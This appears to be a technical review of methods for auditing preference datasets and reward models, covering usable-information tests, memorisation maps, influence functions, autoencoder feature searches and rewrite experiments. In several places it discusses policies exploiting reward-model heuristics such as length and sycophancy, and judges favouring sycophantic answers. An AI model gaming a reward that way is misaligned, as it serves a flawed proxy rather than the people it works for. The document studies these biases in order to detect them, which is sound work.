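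This doesn't undermine the main finding about SHP. The estimate for length alone is five times the known error, and if the last model did underperform, the case for calling length necessary is stronger than 0.073 bits suggests. The first sum is less certain because it exceeds the full-text estimate by 0.018 bits, which is not much larger than the known error, so stating the length may or may not have helped T5-base. A tolerance of 0.01 bits is also too small for borderline cases. It would be better to train each model several times with different random seeds and choose an ε larger than the spread of the results.

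### Other features

Zhang and colleagues expected rarer words to affect people's preferences in SHP. They measured how rare each word is in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English, and averaged this over the response. This feature gave 0.006 bits, below ε, so it counts as inapplicable. An error elsewhere in the same study was 0.013 bits, larger than this value, so the effect of rare words is probably small or absent.

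Of the six individual forums that Zhang and colleagues list, only one about cars (0.0286 bits) and one about science (0.0171 bits) exceed ε. They take these two as evidence that word rarity matters where a forum requires specialist knowledge. But physics, philosophy and medicine require it too, and their estimates are negative, the lowest being −0.0861 bits for the medical forum, askdocs. True usable information is never negative. If each estimate comes from a model trained on that forum alone, the one for askdocs is wrong by at least 0.086 bits, three times the largest positive estimate, and the two positive results are untrustworthy. If all six come from one model trained on the whole of SHP, a negative average is possible, and would mean that the pattern the model learned from Reddit as a whole makes its predictions worse on medical questions. The two positive results could then be real,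 but specialist knowledge still wouldn't explain the results for most of the forums.

Using a list of 1,383 words, Zhang and colleagues found profanity applicable but not sufficient in HH's harmlessness data, which they regard as the desirable outcome. If profanity had been inapplicable, that would have suggested that the dataset fails to cover an important kind of harmful speech, while sufficiency would have suggested that it reduces harm to swearing.

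They also read the eight pairs with the lowest PVI in the harmlessness data and judged three to be mislabelled and three ambiguous. In one of the mislabelled pairs, the reply marked as better says where to buy fake number plates, while the other asks whether the user is hiding from the police. Workers in this part of HH picked the *more* harmful reply, so a worker who lost track of the instruction would produce this kind of error, though nobody has checked whether that happened. Eight pairs are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

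#### UltraFeedback

Some of UltraFeedback's text is not in English, and Zhang and colleagues noticed that much of it looked badly translated. When they kept only the non-English words, T5-base extracted 0.0003 bits of usable information, compared with 0.0247 bits from the full text. They conclude that UltraFeedback is in practice a monolingual dataset. This may be too strong, because usable information depends on the model. T5-base learned mainly from English text, and a model fluent in more languages might extract more from the same words. The estimate is also an average over all pairs, so it would be low for any kind of text that appears in few pairs, even if it was very informative in those pairs.

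The tests average over all pairs, so they can miss a heuristic that few pairs contain. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of pairs, and only in the chosen response. Each of those pairs contributes at most 1 bit, so the average over the dataset is at most 0.01 bits, which does not exceed ε. A reward model might still learn to give the phrase a large bonus, and a policy could then put it in every response. A fixed ε also lets a feature account for a larger share of the usable information when a dataset has little of it. In UltraFeedback, a feature could account for 40% of the usable information and still fall just short of 0.01 bits.

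Another test measured how much information the text adds beyond the difference between GPT-4's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. Flan-T5-XL, a larger relative of T5-base, extracted only 0.0026 additional bits. Zhang and colleagues would have preferred a larger contribution from the text, but UltraFeedback's labels come from those same scores, so a model given the difference already has the label and the text can add nothing.

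### From accuracy to bits

Many heuristics amount to a simple rule such as "choose the longer response". If the rule is right for a share a of the pairs, and the order of the responses is random, a model that sees only the rule's choice can extract

I = 1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a) bits.

On WebGPT, the rule "choose the longer response" is right 55.7% of the time, so the two logarithms are −0.844 and −1.175. Multiplying them by 0.557 and 0.443 gives −0.470 and −0.520, which leaves about 0.009 bits. This is below ε. A rule needs an accuracy of about 55.9% to exceed 0.01 bits.

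The table compares this measure with the accuracies and correlations that Singhal and colleagues found in their three datasets. The fourth row divides the rule's bits by the bits that the same formula gives for the reward model's accuracy.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of "choose the longer response" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Usable information in that rule (bits) | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
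| Bits equivalent to the reward model's accuracy | 0.038 | 0.119 | 0.278 |
| Rule's bits as a share of the reward model's | 24% | 23% | 18% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On a test of which response is longer, length would count as inapplicable in only one of the three datasets, WebGPT. Yet WebGPT's reward model had the strongest correlation with length. Dividing by the reward model's own bits ranks WebGPT first by a small margin and RLCD last, although RLCD's correlation is nearly as high as WebGPT's.

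WebGPT might still exceed ε on the test that Zhang and colleagues use, because the size of the length difference can be informative as well as its sign. Suppose the longer response wins 50% of the time in the half of the pairs with similar lengths and 61.4% of the time in the other half. The overall accuracy is still 55.7%, but a model that can distinguish the halves extracts 0.019 bits, twice as many as before. For the same reason, we cannot infer from the 0.066 bits in SHP how often the longer comment wins. If a calibrated model extracts 0.066 bits, its accuracy is at most 65%.

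Lowering ε would flag weaker heuristics, but it would also flag features because of estimation error. Weak heuristics are easy to miss because usable information falls faster than the reward bonus as a rule's accuracy a approaches 50%. Close to 50%, usable information is roughly 2.9 × (a − 0.5)², so halving a rule's advantage over chance divides its information by four. The reward bonus that a calibrated model would give the longer response is log(a / (1 − a)), or roughly 4 × (a − 0.5), which only halves. Between RLCD and WebGPT, the information in the rule falls by a factor of more than five, while the calibrated bonus falls from 0.54 to 0.23. As the earlier calculation for WebGPT showed, even the smaller bonus can make a longer response hundreds of times as likely under the optimal policy, so a heuristic that provides negligible information about the labels can still be well worth exploiting.

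### Information in the data and reliance by the model

The tests measure usable information, which is how well a family of models could, at best, predict the labels from a feature. They don't measure reliance, which is how much one trained reward model's scores depend on that feature. When T5-base receives only a length difference, its predictions can't depend on anything else. A reward model receives the whole text, so it can weight length more heavily than the labels justify, or hardly at all if other features predict the same pairs equally well. Its reliance also depends on which features it learns most easily, what it learned in earlier training, and which pairs dominate the updates.

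A reward model can rely on length even when length barely predicts the labels, as happened with RLCD. Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD pairs separately within each 10-token range of length difference. After this, neither the sign nor the size of the difference could have predicted the labels much better than chance, and an applicability test for length should have given a value near zero. Yet the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, the same procedure brought the correlation down to −0.13 and −0.09, so removing the information did remove most of the reliance there. A developer could not have told which outcome to expect by testing the data alone, and would have had to train the reward model and examine its scores.

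## Memorisation and influence of individual pairs

A data map records predictions for pairs that the model is training on, while PVI uses pairs held out of training. Neither measures the effect of training on a particular pair. A reward model that ranks a pair correctly may have learned something that applies to other pairs, or it may only have memorised that pair's label. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the model would have predicted if it had never seen the pair.

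### Counterfactual memorisation

The usual approach is to train the same model many times on different subsets of the data, so that each pair is in some subsets and missing from others. Write p for the probability that a trained model gives to the recorded label. Then

training score = mean of p over the models that trained on the pair

held-out score = mean of p over the models that did not

counterfactual memorisation = training score − held-out score

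Here are four invented pairs:

| Pair | Training score | Held-out score | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Exception | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Undecided | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Missed | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Three of the pairs have the same memorisation, although the models predict one label well, are unsure of another and get the third wrong. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore plot both scores on a *memorisation map*, with the training score on the horizontal axis and the held-out score on the vertical. Pairs with no memorisation lie on the diagonal. The most memorised pairs are at the bottom right, where models predict the label only if they have trained on the pair.

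Flipping a label has a different effect here than on a data map. Models that never trained on the pair are unaffected, so its held-out score changes from p to 1 − p. Models that trained on it would have learned the opposite label, and if they can memorise either label equally well, the training score hardly changes. The typical pair would move from (0.95, 0.90) to about (0.95, 0.10), and its memorisation would rise from 0.05 to 0.85. A label error in an otherwise easy pair therefore ends up at the bottom right, but so does a correct label that contradicts a heuristic, so position on the map does not distinguish the two.

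### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on PRISM and 25 on the English part of Community Alignment, all starting from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 runs on its dataset and held out of the other five. They kept each user's choices together when splitting the data, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from some conversations and use them to predict the held-out ones.

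Accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one epoch, but the researchers trained for three to study memorisation. After the first epoch, accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stops after one epoch should see less memorisation. Even after three epochs, highly memorised pairs were rare, and most pairs lay near the top right of the map, where models predict a pair's label well whether or not they trained on that pair.

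To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues used software and language models to measure 84 features of each response, such as its length, emotional tone, politeness and whether it did what the user asked. They added the datasets' information about users and responding models. A small neural network then predicted each pair's scores from the differences between its chosen and rejected responses. On unseen PRISM pairs, it explained 56% of the variance in training scores, 52% in held-out scores and 39% in memorisation. For Community Alignment, the figures were 63%, 38% and 33%.

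They used SHAP to split each of the network's predictions into the average prediction plus one contribution from each feature. The table gives the average absolute value of these contributions for the most important groups of features.

| Dataset | Group of features | Training score | Held-out score | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
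| PRISM | Gap between the user's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Community Alignment | Gap estimated from other users' choices | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Community Alignment | Information about the user | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community Alignment | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

#### Pairs with a clear preference

In PRISM, the training score rose steadily with the gap between the user's ratings of the two responses, while the held-out score barely changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that a good reward model would predict obvious preferences without training on them, and memorise only subtle or controversial pairs.

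The way they trained and measured the models could explain part of this pattern. On PRISM, they used a version of the loss that asks for a larger margin when the user's ratings are further apart. In the original recipe, from the Llama 2 language model, the loss is −log σ(m − k), with a larger k for a larger gap. Verhoeven and colleagues set k between 0 and 1. At a margin of 2, raising k from 0 to 1 increases the push towards a still larger margin from 0.119 to 0.269. (The formula in their appendix adds k instead of subtracting it, but it also subtracts the chosen response's reward from itself, so it is probably a misprint.)

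Community Alignment has no ratings, so the gap was estimated from prompts that several users had answered. A reward model's input does not identify the user. If two users make opposite choices between the same two responses, the probabilities the model assigns to their labels add up to 1, so it cannot memorise both. Training scores must therefore be lower where users disagree, regardless of what the model memorises.

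The held-out scores on PRISM are better evidence of a problem, because they suggest that these reward models can hardly tell a strong preference from a weak one in pairs they have not seen.

#### Responding models and recruitment waves

PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and which model wrote each response was the best predictor of memorisation. The reward models favoured some language models over others. When a user rejected a response from a favoured model, the held-out score fell a long way but the training score fell only moderately, so the reward models had memorised these exceptions.

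Verhoeven and colleagues may be too strict in regarding the identity of the responding model as an artefact with little bearing on human preferences in general. The reward models ranked the 21 models much as users did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81, and users may have preferred some models because their answers were better. None of the 84 features measures whether an answer is correct, so the analysis cannot separate a model's style from the quality of its answers.

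In Community Alignment, where all the responses came from one model, the held-out score was much lower for users with no education beyond secondary school. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorise the recruitment wave.

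The data hardly support that conclusion, because wave and education almost coincide. Only about 2% of users, around 15 people, had this level of education and came from the first wave. It also seems more likely that the models memorised these users' pairs one by one, rather than the wave itself, and learned little that carried over to similar people. Whenever some of these users were held out, most of the others were still in the training data, so a model that had learned what the group tends to prefer should have predicted the held-out members better than these models did.

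#### Exceptions to the length heuristic

Length and complexity affected held-out scores at least twice as much as training scores in both datasets. The models predicted unseen pairs well when the chosen response was longer or more complex than the rejected one, and badly when it was shorter or simpler. They memorised the labels of these exceptions in their training data, which made the difference smaller there, but they still favoured the longer response in unseen pairs.

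A reward model can therefore seem less reliant on length when tested on its own training pairs. A policy writes new responses, so it can exploit only the heuristic that the reward model applies to unseen text. Verhoeven and colleagues did not train any policies, but their result suggests that checks for reliance on a feature should use held-out pairs.

Refusals followed the same pattern. The models predicted that responses that did what the user asked would win, so they had to memorise pairs in which the user preferred a refusal. Sycophancy had little effect overall, but one feature, accepting the user's framing of an issue without question, predicted memorisation because the models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the chosen response had it. A heuristic that favoured agreement would have made them do better on those pairs.

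#### Politically charged pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues also looked for features that nobody had listed in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns its own features and describes each pair with only a few of them, in this case about four out of 32. Its input was the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two responses, and they trained it to predict which of four regions of the memorisation map a pair belonged to. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and a smaller model checked the descriptions on other pairs.

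In PRISM, pairs with high scores on both axes tended to have long, neutral chosen responses that did what the user asked. The most memorised pairs had brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling scores on both axes often involved responses that took sides on political controversies.

A middling training score may mean that the model could not memorise these pairs because similar pairs had opposite labels, as would happen if users with different politics chose opposite responses. That fits the explanation Verhoeven and colleagues offer, but PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so they could not check whether people disagreed about these pairs. The evidence for what the features mean is also weak. One description linked to this region, "gives detailed factual background on conflict", had a correlation of only 0.22 with the feature it described. In Community Alignment,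 the regions were hard to distinguish.

#### How far the results extend

All these findings are associations between features and scores. The researchers did not lengthen a response or change its author to see whether its memorisation changed. The held-out scores are also imprecise. If a pair's probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the average of five runs would have a standard error of 0.09, which is large enough to make it hard to tell a moderately memorised pair from an ordinary one.

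The model had only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers used LoRA to train a set of added weights about 2% of that size. Earlier studies found that LoRA leads to less memorisation than training the whole network. A smaller experiment on PRISM used a 3-billion-parameter model and held each pair out only twice. It gave strongly correlated scores and slightly more memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to models above 10 billion parameters, a size that many current reward models exceed.

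### The influence of a pair on other predictions

Counterfactual memorisation measures how training on a pair changes the prediction for that same pair. Finding the pairs from which a model learns a heuristic also requires measuring how each pair changes predictions for other pairs. The direct way is to remove each pair in turn, retrain, and compare the loss on a separate validation set with that of a model trained on all the pairs. For 100,000 pairs, this would take 100,001 training runs.

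An *influence function* estimates the result from one trained model. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training pair, which lists how fast that loss changes with each parameter of the network. Let g_val be the gradient of the validation loss, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Giving the pair a little extra weight ε in training moves the parameters by about −ε H⁻¹g. Multiplying this by g_val gives the change in validation loss, so

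influence = −g_valᵀ H⁻¹ g.

A positive influence means that the pair raises the validation loss and is harmful by that standard. Removing one of N pairs changes the validation loss by about −influence / N.

For the Bradley–Terry loss, g equals −(1 − P) times the gradient of the margin, where P is the probability of the recorded choice.

Suppose a reward model has one parameter, the reward for every extra 100 tokens, set to 0.5. Let H also be 0.5. In one training pair, the chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in another it is 200 tokens shorter. The table gives the influence of each training pair on two possible validation pairs, whose responses differ in length by 100 tokens.

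| Training pair | Validation pair with the shorter response chosen | Validation pair with the longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Shorter response chosen | −1.82 | 1.10 |

For example, the first entry is 0.622 × 0.269 × 2 / 0.5, where 0.622 and 0.269 are the two values of 1 − P. Each training pair is harmful when measured on one validation pair and helpful when measured on the other, although both may have correct labels.

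Real networks violate the formula's assumptions, including that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. The Hessian also has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so researchers usually restrict the calculation to LoRA's added weights and approximate H⁻¹. The crudest approximation omits H⁻¹, which gives *gradient similarity*, a measure of whether the training pair and the validation set move the parameters in the same direction.

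#### Detecting biased labels

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence can identify labels that favour length. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response became the chosen one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the altered data, then calculated each training pair's influence on a "Concise" validation set of 2,629 pairs in which annotators had chosen the shorter response. In a similar experiment on sycophancy, they flipped 4.17% of the labels and used 171 validation pairs.

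The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Ranking pairs by influence gave an AUC of 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Ranking them by the reward model's low confidence in their labels gave 0.616 and 0.585.

The length result is less impressive than it appears, because every flip made the longer response the chosen one. A rule that flagged all pairs with a longer chosen response would therefore catch every flip. If the chosen response was longer in 57% of the original pairs, as in the validation data, this rule would have an AUC of about 0.7. Influence does better, but a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the flipped pairs also flags 34% of the others. In total, it flags about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only one in seven of those is flipped.

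Min and colleagues also applied the method to Anthropic's original labels. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. This is the best evidence that influence finds questionable labels in real preference data, though disagreement between annotators does not prove that the original label was a mistake.

When the researchers flipped the most harmful labels in the altered data and retrained, accuracy on the Concise set rose from 50% to as much as 64%. On the remaining validation pairs, in which annotators had chosen the longer response, it fell from 45% to 38%. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of 47% before the correction and 49% after, the same as a model trained on the unaltered labels. None of these results is better than guessing, and flipping the labels mostly reduced errors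 on one set while adding errors on the other. It is unclear why such a large model learned so little from these pairs.

#### Removing harmful pairs

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, removed the pairs with the most harmful influence and retrained the reward model. They used about 8,500 pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 validation pairs. To save computation, they left out the original texts, so the reward model could not score summaries for accuracy.

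Removing the worst 10% of pairs raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over training on all of them. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias acknowledge that the gain is not statistically significant. Gradient similarity was no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs. But the pairs it ranked worst were mostly the same as those ranked worst by the influence function, so the difference between the two methods may also be noise.

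Gradient similarity was clearly better than the influence function at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, whereas removing the influence function's top 30% lowered it to about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the Hessian matters mainly for harmful pairs, which may lie where the loss is more sharply curved, but they did not test this explanation.

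In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about which pairs are most helpful. They trained two small language models with DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. At each epoch, they divided the pairs into thirds by gradient similarity to a validation set and continued training on one third at a time.

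Training on the least helpful third raised the loss on test pairs, as expected. With the most helpful third, the loss fell and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. The researchers interpret this as overfitting, in which a few pairs gain very large margins while the margins of many others shrink. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily. They therefore propose a *truncated influence function*, which keeps pairs with medium influence and discards both extremes. They reason that validation labels are subjective, so a pair that matches them extremely well may reflect quirks of the validation set.

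This is hard to reconcile with Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's finding that a reward model's performance fell to chance when they removed its most helpful pairs. The two experiments used different training methods and data, and the test set for the comparison of thirds had only 300 pairs, so neither experiment settles whether to keep the top-ranked pairs.

Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one high-end processor, even for a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced it with two scores that took five minutes. One is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the validation set, and the other is the margin that DPO implies. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B trained on the 64% of pairs in the middle range of both scores had a win rate of 87% against its starting point, compared with 78% when trained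 on all the data and 76% when trained on a random 64%.

The selected pairs differed between language models, but overlapped more within a model family. The researchers conclude that a pair's value depends on the model that trains on it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also reports that the most influential examples differed between models. Its training data was harmful advice, not preference pairs, and it found no clear sign that related models agreed more. A list of harmful pairs calculated with a small model may therefore be a poor guide to which pairs harm a larger one.

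#### The need for a trusted validation set

An influence score is only as reliable as the validation set used to compute it. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias drew their validation set at random from the same dataset as their training pairs, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues held out a fifth of UltraFeedback for validation in their main experiments. Any bias in GPT-4's judgements of UltraFeedback is therefore in both the training and validation data, so pairs that teach the bias will count as helpful. Discarding the pairs with the highest and lowest scores does not solve this, because the scores of the remaining pairs depend on the same validation labels.

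Min and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing validation pairs that contradict the heuristic. Fifty examples were enough in their experiments, but the examples have to resemble the training data. The AUC for length fell from 0.800 to 0.620 when the validation set came from another preference dataset, HelpSteer2.

Someone also has to suspect the heuristic beforehand and decide which pairs represent good judgement. That decision is harder when people disagree about the labels. The Concise set consists of ordinary crowdworker choices, selected only because the shorter response won, so a preference for a longer response counts as harmful even when the prompt asked for detail.

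## Finding heuristics nobody named and confirming them by rewriting responses

A data map does not show which feature made a pair easy, and the tests in *Data Checklist* start from a feature that someone already suspects. Newer methods search for features automatically, but they only find candidates, which are features that tend to accompany a label or a high reward. To show that a reward model responds to a candidate, researchers have to change only that feature in a response and measure how the reward changes.

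### Searching for candidates

#### Features learned from pairs of responses

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Verhoeven and colleagues used to describe memorised pairs. They represent each response as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning and style, and subtract one embedding from the other. The autoencoder then approximates the difference d as a sum of learned directions:

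d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

For any one pair, nearly all the weights z are zero. If most pairs with a large z₁ have one response that tells a joke and one that doesn't, then feature 1 is probably "tells a joke". Regressing the preference labels on the weights shows which features predict that a response will be preferred.

The autoencoder shows which preferences a dataset could measure, because a feature appears only if the responses in some pairs differ on it. The regression then shows which of those preferences the annotators expressed. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that, across seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most of the predictable part of the labels.

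Some features had opposite effects in different datasets. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while HH and PRISM annotators preferred responses without them. The groups may have different tastes, but the Reddit jokes may also have been funnier, since people wrote the Reddit comments and language models wrote the HH and PRISM responses.

On LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples raised the safety of the trained model by 37% without reducing its general performance. The voters may well have preferred the toxic answers, so their votes were not necessarily label errors. Relabelling them can still be a good decision, but it replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's.

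An autoencoder can also go inside the reward model, so that its features describe what the model represents rather than what varies in the data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to describe what the texts that activated each feature had in common. One feature whose activation was associated with human preferences responds to "structured, analytical content" about calculation, programming or mathematics. That description covers both sound reasoning and the appearance of it, and only the appearance would be a heuristic.

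A simpler approach is to ask a language model why people chose as they did. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) gave GPT-4o a question, two responses and the user's choice, and asked it to explain the choice. From 18,319 comparisons, GPT-4o produced 4,469 preferences, which the researchers then refined and grouped. The weakness is that GPT-4o is given the outcome and can always produce a respectable reason for it. If a user picked the longer answer without reading either, GPT-4o might still attribute the choice to the answer's thoroughness.

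#### Regressing rewards on many features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, looked for features in the rewards instead of the labels. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response in 160,800 HH pairs for 19 features. Two were *target features*, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the data was supposed to teach. The other 17 were *spoiler features*, such as eloquence and positive tone, which a reward model might learn by accident. They then fitted the same kind of weighted sum that Lamparth and colleagues use to measure reliance, with a separate constant α for each pair:

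r(x, y) = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + …

where t is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Revel and colleagues call the coefficient β, measured in reward points, the *feature imprint*. Subtracting the equation for the rejected response from the one for the chosen response removes α:

m = β₁(t₁ of chosen − t₁ of rejected) + β₂(t₂ of chosen − t₂ of rejected) + …

A feature therefore affects the estimate only through pairs in which exactly one response has it.

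Revel and colleagues compared two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained before HH was added to the training data and one trained after. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. When a harmful, eloquent response competes with a harmless, clumsy one, the first model's imprints give the harmful response a margin of 1.40 + 0.85 = 2.25, or a 90% chance of winning. The second model's imprints give it a margin of 0.81 − 2.09 = −1.28, or a 22% chance. Training on HH evidently made the model favor harmless responses, as intended, although eloquence was still worth more than a third as much as harmlessness.

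The regression tests many named features at once and can reveal an unexpected one among them, but it can't discover a feature outside its list. If eloquent answers also tend to have some unlisted virtue, the regression attributes the reward for that virtue to eloquence. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't identify spoiler features systematically, and that some of GPT-4's labels change when another language model does the labelling.

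They also measured *alignment resistance*, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. It is the same as one minus accuracy on the training data. The abstract connects the figure of 26% to the part of the data where GPT-4 disagreed with the human label, but the calculation in the paper covers all pairs:

| First model → second model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the human label |
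|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 26% | 74% |
| Right → right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong → wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right → wrong | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4's labels favoured neither response in 73% of pairs, so the last column must describe the other 27%. Where both reward models contradicted the human label, GPT-4 usually did too. Revel and colleagues infer that the models share a standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the one in the data. The human labels could be wrong in those pairs, or GPT-4 and the reward models could have picked up the same bias from similar text. The models' agreement is consistent with either explanation.

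#### Patterns written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had GPT-4o read small batches of unlabelled examples, propose superficial patterns such as "more than three bullet points", and write each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checked that the code matched the description. They then merged near-duplicates, ran each pattern on the whole sample, and kept those that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The statistical test corrects for the number of patterns tried, because some of several hundred patterns would appear to predict the labels by chance.

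They applied this search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with six subsets. The odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome for responses with the pattern by the odds for responses without it. Precision is the share of responses with the pattern that have the outcome.

| Subset | Pattern in the response | Outcome | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
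| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
| Safety | An apology | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Math | "Step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 | 50% |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% |

In Math, half the responses with the phrase "step by step" were chosen, which is odds of 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 3.75 means that responses without the phrase had odds of 1 to 3.75, or a 21% chance of being chosen. Most Math responses were therefore rejected, so a precision of 82% for rejection is less striking than it would be in a balanced set. In the sixth subset, which tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

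Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the search recovered known reward-model biases, but this experiment did not use a reward model. The longer responses in Focus and Ties were also more often rejected, which is the opposite of the usual length heuristic. A reward model that favoured length would lose points on those subsets. The benchmark's designers may have built in this pattern to catch such models.

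Several of the patterns are also good reasons to choose a response. In Safety, refusing a request for someone's personal information had an odds ratio of 161, and refusing is usually right. In Ties, responses that named a Hogwarts house were chosen more often. Ravuru and Srivastava call this annotation noise, but the same pattern would appear if a question asked for the name of a house. A person still has to judge whether each pattern deserves a reward. The search also misses anything that a line of code can't express, such as condescension, which an autoencoder might find.

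### Confirming that a model responds

Ravuru and Srivastava went on to test whether text classifiers rely on the patterns found in a dataset. They found ten patterns in MultiNLI and had GPT-4o edit examples to remove each pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with a pattern fell by enough, they counted that pattern as exploited. BERT exploited nine of the ten and RoBERTa six, although both were trained on the same data.

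The tenth pattern, which combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second, had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong association between a pattern and the labels doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. That's true, but this pattern is a poor example. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, almost the same as the 7.9 points for negation, which passed. The difference is that they had 421 edited examples for negation and only 27 for this pattern, too few for a reliable test.

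#### One response, rewritten

The same test on a reward model needs only a response and a rewrite. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and the response is: "Rinse the stain with cold water, cover it with salt for ten minutes, then wash the shirt." A language model makes it longer: "The first thing to do is rinse the stain with cold water. Once you have done that, cover it with salt and leave the salt there for ten minutes. When the ten minutes are up, wash the shirt." The advice is the same. Here are some invented rewards:

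| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 |
| Longer rewrite | 1.7 |
| Longer rewrite, shortened again | 1.5 |

Both versions answer the same prompt, so their rewards are comparable. The longer one scores 0.5 more than the original, but some of that may come from the rewriting itself, because language models tend to smooth the phrasing of whatever they rewrite and the reward model may score smoother phrasing higher. To correct for this, the language model shortens its own longer version, as shown in the third row. Both versions being compared are then rewrites, and the longer one scores only 0.2 more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 0.2 gives the longer version a 55% chance of being preferred, compared with 62% for the uncorrected margin of 0.5.

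One pair of original and rewritten responses is weak evidence, so researchers average the difference in reward over many prompts. They also need to ask people which version they prefer. If people have no preference, the average difference should be zero, and a consistent gap of 0.2 would be a sign that the reward model over-weights the feature that was changed. Combining rewrites with human comparisons is the closest available test for over-weighting.

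#### Where reward models and people part

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) ran this experiment with double rewrites for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote answers to 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and three language models acting as judges.

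They report a *skew rate*, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and a *miscalibration rate*, the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Despite its name, the miscalibration rate doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

| Feature increased | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
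| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

On average, the models and the human majority disagreed on 39.4% of pairs. For reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness and was lowest on structure. The language-model judges had a different weakness, preferring the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time.

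Structure and length show why the comparison with people matters. The reward models favoured structure far more strongly than length, but so did people, so the preference for structure looks legitimate, at least for these questions. Length is the better candidate for an exploitable heuristic. Jargon is easier to miss, because the reward models preferred the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time, but that was still more than twice as often as people did.

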